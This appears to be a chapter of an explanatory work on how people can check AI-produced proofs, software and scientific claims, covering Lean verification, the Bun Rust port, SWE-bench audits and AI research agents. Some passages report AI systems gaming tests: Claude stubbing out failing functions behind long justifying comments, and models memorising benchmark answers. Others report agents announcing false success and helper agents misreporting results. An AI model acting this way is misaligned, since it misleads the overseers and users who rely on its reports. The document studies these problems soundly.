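They also used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches, and their prompts stated what they suspected, which encourages a model to find one. But they traced both discrepancies through the published code in detail, so other mathematicians can confirm them without relying on the model.

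Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They want the paper to go through the same peer review as any other. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible, but if so, the critics are right on the main point, because Lean checked only one of the proofs.

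The paper's theoretical argument is less worrying in practice. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical English is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works in every case, but mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code. A blueprint would make the comparison easier. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a blueprint as a map of every formalised statement in a proof and the dependencies between them. A reader who saw the two estimates side by side could notice the extra derivative, but someone would still have to check that the English and Lean versions matched everywhere else.

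### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof of every result in an earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and had taken responsibility for the results' correctness. This time many results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of those could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported.

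OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formalisation by then, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, put the number at 300 in Information Age (2026). Quanta Magazine later gave the share with formal proofs as about a third, so the sources may be counting different things.

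A sign error caused all three withdrawals. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The article also cites a company representative as saying that about half the results had appeared without full verification. Human mathematicians make mistakes too. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. These cases don't show whether the human or the OpenAI papers are more reliable, because Axiom formalised the arguments in full, while OpenAI's early corrections came from an internal audit.

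When papers in a release rely on one another, an error in one can spread to the others. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days after publication. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 73%.

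Leech and colleagues also found that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results, this is easy to check. The release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of zeta. A problem that requires new definitions leaves more room for mistakes, since a reader has to check each definition as well as the theorem.

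A Lean proof also cannot establish that a result is new or important, or that a company has described its origin accurately. OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

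Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. One of Lee's senior colleagues looked up a favourite problem and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mathematicians used to write a proof for their colleagues first and formalise it later, if at all. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing an explanation that others could follow.

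### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its extension to Dirichlet L-functions. Those results no longer need the assumption, whether or not anyone can follow Alpöge's argument. Certainty is also valuable when a proof already has an explanation. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages and took a long time to settle. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University wrote "This is huge!!" to Quanta Magazine after a formal check succeeded in November 2026.

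Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, spent much of 2019 on a proof. He could explain why the result was true, but he still had small doubts about the proof, and nobody else knew the area well enough to settle them. In 2020 he asked Lean users to check it, and half a year later they confirmed it was correct. Alpöge, by contrast, is certain of a theorem whose proof he does not fully understand. He has written that he is presenting a complete argument before having "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026).

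James Maynard, another Fields Medallist, was "super excited" by the news but called it "slightly unsatisfying" to receive the proof from an AI system, according to International Business Times. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a proof both correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, as reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who understands a proof can see which of its assumptions matter and where else its methods might work. Buzzard, whose criteria the Riemann proof met, has complained that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

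The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians, goes further and questions whether work of this kind should count as an advance in mathematics. Other researchers dismissed this as professional self-interest. The objection also sets a standard that some human mathematics does not meet. No one had ever fully understood the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, although specialists could explain their own parts. Explanations of even parts of the Riemann proof are only beginning to appear.

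Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the methods in the Riemann proof to other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Lean certificate does not cover this draft. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating a Lean proof back into English raises the same difficulty as translating English into Lean, because somebody has to confirm that the two arguments match. Mathematicians will therefore have to check the draft by reading it.

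## How can engineers test a design or program that an AI produced?

Engineers can test a program or a machine before anyone understands how it works. They usually start with cheap checks, such as reading the design and running automated tests, then move on to simulation, a prototype and a limited release. The later checks are closer to real use and catch faults that the earlier ones miss, but they cost more, and a failure during them does more damage.

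### From review to limited release

Reviewers read the drawings or the code before anyone spends money on parts. At the electric-bus company, a reviewer who knew northern cities could notice that the specification for the new battery cell did not mention cold weather. Reading is good for finding omissions, such as a missing cut-off for the charger, but poor for finding faults that look correct on the page or appear only when two parts work together.

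Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Repeating the tests after every change catches old faults that return, but the tests miss any case that nobody thought to include. When nobody knows the right answer, Cook suggests consistency checks, such as confirming that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out, or that a calculation conserves energy. If a new battery cell appears to give back more energy than the charger put in, something is wrong with the data or the design. A sound design must pass such checks, but passing them doesn't prove it is safe, since a cell can conserve energy and still catch fire.

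In an afternoon, a simulation can test the battery cell over a winter of charging and in crashes that would be dangerous to stage. However, it can reveal only effects that its equations include. If the agent used the same simulator to design the cell, a good result adds little evidence, because the design may depend on the simulator's errors. The engineers should use a different simulator, and first confirm that it predicts the behaviour of cells they have already measured.

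A prototype can show physical effects that the simulation left out, such as a leaking seal or a swelling electrode. But a company builds only a few prototypes, often by hand. They reveal little about a defect that will affect one factory-made cell in 10,000, or about ten years of ageing.

In a limited release, the company might run twenty buses for one winter on routes near the depot. Drivers will do things no engineer planned for, and the company will learn from this if it monitors the buses and can withdraw them quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of learning by doing appropriate for new technologies when some failures are acceptable. It does not suit systems whose first failure could be irreversible, although they suggest that similar methods could detect near misses there.

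### What the tests confirmed in the Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers manage memory by hand, and Bun had crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't neutral, but he describes the mistakes in detail and the code is public.

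Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and two others, which saw only the change itself, looked for reasons it was wrong. In one case the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would close it later, then freed the block immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy caught the fault. Sumner read much of the code himself, though the port added more than a million lines.

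Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run on the new version unchanged. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and before merging the code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running. This was strong evidence that the new Bun behaved like the old one in the situations the tests covered.

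Nineteen known regressions, things that had worked before but no longer did, appeared anyway. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler keeps in debugging builds but removes from the finished product, so the finished product skipped the step. Another regression occurred because the port left a block size at a placeholder value of 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that only large projects reached.

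Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why the test suite that missed plenty of bugs in the old Bun should be good enough for a million new lines. He is right that the tests could not show the new code to be free of faults. Sumner himself counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. But a port, unlike a new program, only has to do what the old program did, so engineers can check it against the old program. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, concludes that the method needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. Most new designs from an AI system will have neither such a test suite nor such an engineer.

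Sumner's team continued checking after the merge. They used fuzzing, running Bun's parsers 100 billion times on unusual inputs generated by a program, which led to about 15 fixes. They also offered the new version as a "canary", an early release for people willing to report problems. The database company Prisma tried it on failures from its own service. Under the old Bun, database connections locked up after a virtual machine paused and resumed, but the Rust version recovered in Prisma's tests. A script that exposed a memory leak pushed the old version's memory use past 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new version stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds.

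The first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the tests had all passed. According to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the team had added 1,517 tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, by Bun user Tero Piirainen, lists promised release dates, starting with 7 July, that the project missed. The release also contained many new features, so the port may not have caused the whole delay. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues, but large programs always have bugs, so this number does not measure the quality of the port.

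### When the tests are wrong

One of Bun's own tests failed because it required a limitation of the old program that the new Rust version didn't have. The test passed only if Bun reported an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, which was more than the old program could handle. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully.

OpenAI found similar mistakes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model is given a problem description and the existing code, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers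 examined each problem and found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that gave the model trouble, but the 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of the set.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests accepted only solutions that named a function "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description included only one.

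OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to retract the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 as broken. Engineers identified 249 in a separate review. OpenAI sells coding models and may prefer to blame the test for their failures. However, another audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

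Tests that are too lenient are more dangerous than tests that are too strict, because they approve bad work rather than reject good work. The engineers in OpenAI's review found that the main flaw in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks was that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the set.

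A model can pass a broken test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. While working on the problem, the model mentioned the parameter, the software version that might have introduced it, and the hidden tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' change histories.

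Training can make this problem worse. Developers often train a coding model by rewarding it when its program passes a set of tests, and the reward makes similar behaviour more likely. Suppose the tests for a tax calculator use three incomes. A program that stores the three correct answers earns the same reward as one that calculates the tax. If shortcuts like this pass more often than honest attempts, training will favour them, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

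Claude took a similar shortcut in the Bun port, though it had not been trained on Bun's tests. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, copies of Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Engineers can make shortcuts harder by keeping some tests secret, generating fresh inputs at random and preventing the agent from editing the tests. The tax calculator with three stored answers would fail on the first new income. An agent can still learn about secret tests through repeated attempts, so engineers need to replace those tests from time to time.

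### How many trials are enough?

Even perfect tests leave some uncertainty about failures that are rare. Suppose that each trial of a system has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

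p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the bound of one fire in a thousand for the 3,000 battery cells that survived a simulated year. Bloomfield and Rushby give "no more than once in a million demands" as an example of a claim that a system rarely fails. Supporting that claim by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the engineers need about 4.7 million trials. If they repair the fault instead, they have a new design and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

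The trials also have to represent real conditions in the right proportions. Suppose 1% of charging takes place below −10 °C and the engineers test only in a warm laboratory. The cell could fail every time it charges in the cold, a failure rate of one in a hundred, and still pass three million trials. Programmers chose Bun's 1.4 million checks, so the checks don't give the bound of about two failures per million that random samples of real use would. Fuzzing has the same limitation. It aims for unusual inputs, so it is better at finding faults than at estimating how often users will meet them.

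For the most dangerous systems, engineers cannot run enough trials. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or 10,000 machines 34 years. Running several independently written programs and comparing their answers does not solve the problem. If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, they will fail together once in a million only if their failures are unrelated. Confirming that joint failure rate directly takes as many trials as testing a single program to the same standard.

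Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose engineers know nothing about a system's failure rate λ and treat every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that distribution:

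∫ t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = t / 2t = 1/2

A system that has run for ten years without an accident therefore has only an even chance of running another ten without one. Engineers who want more confidence need evidence beyond the record, such as knowledge of how the system works or a proof about its design.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, instead of trials, to check a program for every input. Engineers write a specification of what the program should do and a mathematical model of how its code runs. They then prove that the code always meets the specification, often using a proof assistant such as Lean.

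The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that its 8,700 lines of C do only what the specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of faults, including crashes and writing outside the permitted area of memory. It took about 20 person-years, and at the same rate, a proof for the original Bun would have taken over 1,200.

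The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, some hand-written machine-level code and the hardware all worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler but not the processor. In 2018 security researchers disclosed Spectre, a processor flaw that lets one program learn another's secrets by measuring how long certain operations take. The original proof did not cover timing, so seL4 could meet its specification while the processor leaked secrets.

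Rust's compiler does a small amount of this work automatically. It accepts ordinary Rust code only if it follows strict rules about memory, so programmers get a guarantee without writing a proof. About 4% of the new Bun is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over responsibility for some of those rules. Many of these blocks deal with older libraries written in other languages, such as the library involved in the memory fault that the AI reviewer caught.

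AI systems could make full proofs much less work by writing them along with the program, but somebody still has to supply the specification. Bun's users, for example, want existing JavaScript programs to keep working, among other things, and nobody has written a complete mathematical statement of that requirement. Cook thinks engineers are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than a proof assistant is to accept a false proof.

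### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible in the model, or only that its probability is below some limit.

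Suppose an AI system designs a charging controller for the buses, and the specification requires every cell to stay below 60 °C. A simple world model says that a current I heats a cell with resistance R at a rate of I²R, while the cell loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air. The cell's temperature then settles at

T = A + I²R/h

where A is the air temperature and h measures the cooling. The engineers do not know the exact values, but they are confident that A is at most 45 °C, R at most 0.03 ohms and h at least 0.5 watts per degree. If the controller never allows more than 15 amps, T is at most 45 + (225 × 0.03)/0.5, or 58.5 °C. A cell that starts below this temperature will stay below it. The proof holds for any controller that respects the limit, even one that nobody understands.

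But no proof can show that the world model matches the world. A damaged cell can develop an internal short circuit, which produces heat even when the charger is off. The equation has no term for this heat, so the cell could catch fire even if the proof contains no errors. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that models of complicated physical systems are too incomplete to support strong guarantees about what an AI system will do.

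Defenders of the approach can answer the objections well in the case of a charger. Engineers already rely on unproven models when they build bridges, and writing the model down lets experts criticise it. The model need not be exact, because it can include wide ranges for uncertain quantities, as the charging example does. Engineers can also compare its predictions with measurements during use. If a cell gets hotter than the equation allows, the controller can disconnect the charger and alert the driver, although this will not stop a short circuit that has already begun.

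These answers are much less convincing for an AGI that advises a government or runs a company. Its effects would depend on how millions of people responded, and nobody has equations that predict this within useful limits. Even the safety specification would be hard to write, because people disagree about which effects count as harm. The approach therefore looks more promising for a guard around an AI system, such as a limit on electric current, than for everything the system might do.

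Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with £59 million. Progress on the proofs has been fast, as the rapid formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, and this should make the verifier's job easier. The world model still depends on measurements. Engineers would have learned about the internal short circuit, for example, by taking damaged cells apart.

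## How can scientists check an AI system's claims about the natural world?

A claim about nature can be false even when every calculation behind it is correct. Suppose the bus company's agent reports that its additive halves the battery cell's loss of capacity, and supplies measurements from 40 cells, half of them with the additive. The agent may have misread the data, for example by treating Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius. It may have tried twenty analyses and reported the one that worked. Or the cells with the additive may also have had electrodes from a fresher batch. In each case, the chemists could check the whole calculation in Lean and find no error.

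*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) explains why more data would not solve this. Lean works from assumptions to a conclusion. Scientists usually work in the other direction, by comparing theories with observations and keeping the theory that predicts them best. A different theory might predict the same observations, so a proof needs extra assumptions, such as a probability model. Even a very simple problem needs them. In one of the paper's examples, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50 and wants to know the chance that the next is black. If the box started with 40 black balls, the chance is 80% if each ball was put back and 75% if not. Lean can check either calculation, but it can't determine whether the balls were put back.

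Empirical claims therefore have no complete certificate, and scientists have to combine several partial checks.

### From raw data to independent experiment

The easiest check is to look at the raw data, the code and the logs of what the AI system did. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a study of two open-source systems that write research papers. The systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into the training data, misused performance metrics and selected results after seeing them. A reader could easily miss these faults in the finished papers, and the investigators needed the logs and code to find them.

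Rerunning an analysis catches missing files, unrecorded settings and results that depend on luck, and rewriting it from scratch catches more problems. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a set of tools with which an AI agent writes the same statistical analysis in two programming languages. The agent has to finish both versions before it runs either, so it cannot adjust a setting after seeing a result. Agreement between the versions shows that the computation is right for that data and plan. But if a thermometer used to collect the data read five degrees too high, both versions will repeat the error. They may also contain the same misreading of the plan, since one AI system writes both.

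Scientists can guard against selective reporting by fixing a prediction in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless battery additive has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one analysis. Over twenty independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An AI agent can run twenty analyses in minutes and may report only the one that seemed to work. If chemists make the agent name one test and one outcome before they build the next 40 battery cells, a useless additive again has a 5% chance of passing.

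An independent experiment tests the most possible sources of error at once, because another laboratory uses its own electrodes, solvent and instruments. If the original chemists repeated the work with the same contaminated solvent, they would probably get the same wrong answer. Research by humans needs this check too. Mo cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies gave a statistically significant result when other researchers repeated them.

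AI systems can produce claims much faster than laboratories can test them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted 200 million structures. Laboratories that measured 100 a day would need almost 5,500 years to check them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which predictions to test, and the system's confidence is an imperfect guide because even high-confidence predictions can contain errors. A 2025 analysis of 74 structures from one family of receptors found that AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to the receptor, an error that could badly mislead a drug designer who trusted the prediction because the shape was right.

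### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, announced in Nature that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days (Szymanski et al., *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). The A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning program analyzed the products to identify them.

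The program identified each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the program compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned these identifications within days. He and other chemists, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, then checked the products one by one. Their reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

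Some of the program's fits were poor. The most common problem, which affected about two-thirds of the claimed successes, was that the calculations assumed each element in a crystal occupied its own set of positions. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered compounds. The ordered and disordered versions can contain the same elements in the same proportions, and their strongest peaks can look almost identical. Ordering usually adds weak peaks, and a crystallographer would look for those before claiming a new compound.

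Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better than the program had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That defence is reasonable for the robotics, since the A-Lab planned and carried out syntheses for 17 days with very little human help. It doesn't support the claim that the materials were new, which was why the announcement attracted so much attention. Critics could test that claim because the team had published its diffraction patterns.

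Later projects identified products more cautiously. Researchers including Ceder developed Dara, a program that tries many combinations of compounds and reports every one that fits the pattern well, so that a chemist can see the alternatives. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2024), Dai and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used robots to carry each sample to two instruments that measure different properties. A reaction had to pass both tests before the robots took it further, and the system automatically repeated promising reactions. These changes make misidentifying a product less likely, but someone still has to check whether other chemists have already made it.

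### Good engineering and poor research

Experiments on AI models need no robots or chemicals, so an AI agent can carry out a whole study on a computer. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have AI systems take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code and the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

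The systems often changed the experiment when it became difficult. In one attempt, Claude was supposed to build a planner that searched ahead through possible moves. When training ran into time limits, Claude wrote a simpler, standard program instead. The test was also too easy to show which method was better, because both the new method and the one it was meant to beat avoided nearly every accident.

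Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring failures:

- The models used outdated software from their training data, even after instructions to use something newer.
- They simplified the method when they met technical trouble.
- They lost track of earlier decisions during long projects.
- They announced success when the results had clearly failed.
- They lacked practical knowledge of the field, and once went on to test a hypothesis although the comparison method was performing 95% below its established level.
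- They designed weak experiments, including one that relied on a single random starting point.

False claims of success often went undetected because the evaluating model read another model's summaries. Trehan and Chopra recommend judging results from the raw logs and data instead. The attempts were also not fully autonomous, since people chose among the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. Even in the successful attempt, a person had to point out that some of the output was degenerate. Four ideas are too few to show how common each failure is, and the models date from 2025.

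A later study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave stronger agents more time and money. It gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

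Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

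The reviewers objected to the research itself. In the personas paper, the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and used a potentially circular measure. In the other paper, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing dense and saw little that was original.

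The logs show how the agents reached such weak results. Both started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small tests. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. In one review, it raised almost the same objection as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not mean others would fail. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

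Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. Looking for fraud would not have revealed these papers' flaws. The reviewers recognized them because they had spent months on the same questions, which few conference referees have done. A company can also get unsound work past referees more easily by submitting many papers. If referees accept 10% of unsound papers, a company that submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it need not mention the rest.

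The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To test whether the choice of model mattered, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a more realistic dataset, but again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new. They plan further tests with newer models.

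### Is it true, is it new, and whose is it?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system, which the company called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. Beside one of these genes, an agent noticed a series of short repeats and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

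Scientists can test the claim without knowing who found the system. Anyone with the DNA sequences can look for the repeats, but finding out what they do takes laboratory work, which human scientists did at Anthropic. Their first experiments suggested that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but its function remains unknown. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Investors reacted before peer review, and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

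Whether the finding is new depends on what others already knew. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the discovery of the repeats beside it. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and found this arrangement more than a year earlier. They had not published it. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication. Both statements can be true, since a laboratory may know of a result that isn't yet in the literature.

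The question of credit is harder to settle. Mestre's team had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists cannot see them. No public evidence shows otherwise, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Anthropic also did not publish the exact prompts it gave the agents, so other scientists cannot tell how much guidance the agents received.

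Mestre's dated drafts could show what his team knew and when. Anthropic could publish the prompts and logs, or repeat the search with a model it finished training before Mestre shared his findings. If the older model also found the repeats, his suspicion would be much less plausible. If it didn't, the reason might just be that it is a weaker model.

The answer also affects how confident scientists should be in the result. If Claude and the Copenhagen team found the same system separately, each finding supports the other, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence if Claude had learned of the system from Mestre's work.

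### Dividing the work

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, mentions a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It concludes that collaboration under human control is the most credible way to use such systems. Three proposals from 2026 set out what the people in these collaborations should do.

Mo proposes matching the amount of review to the stakes. Software would check every result for consistency and basic statistical errors. People would read a random sample and anything the software flagged, and would review the most important claims in full. An agent would also have to stop for human review at certain points, such as when it moved from exploring ideas to testing one, or when its confidence dropped. At the bus company, software could check routine charging data, while chemists fully examined any claim that the cell cannot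 catch fire. But somebody has to classify the claims correctly, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop for low confidence. Mo offers the scheme as a starting point and has not tested it as a whole.

Eigner and colleagues want a person to make decisions at four fixed points, partly in response to OpenAI's October mathematics release. The person first states the claims. After software has checked them, the person confirms that the software interpreted them correctly. An audit then looks for differences between each claim and what the software tested, and the person decides how to handle them. Finally, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts. If each decision took half an hour, 100 papers would need 200 hours, or five working weeks.

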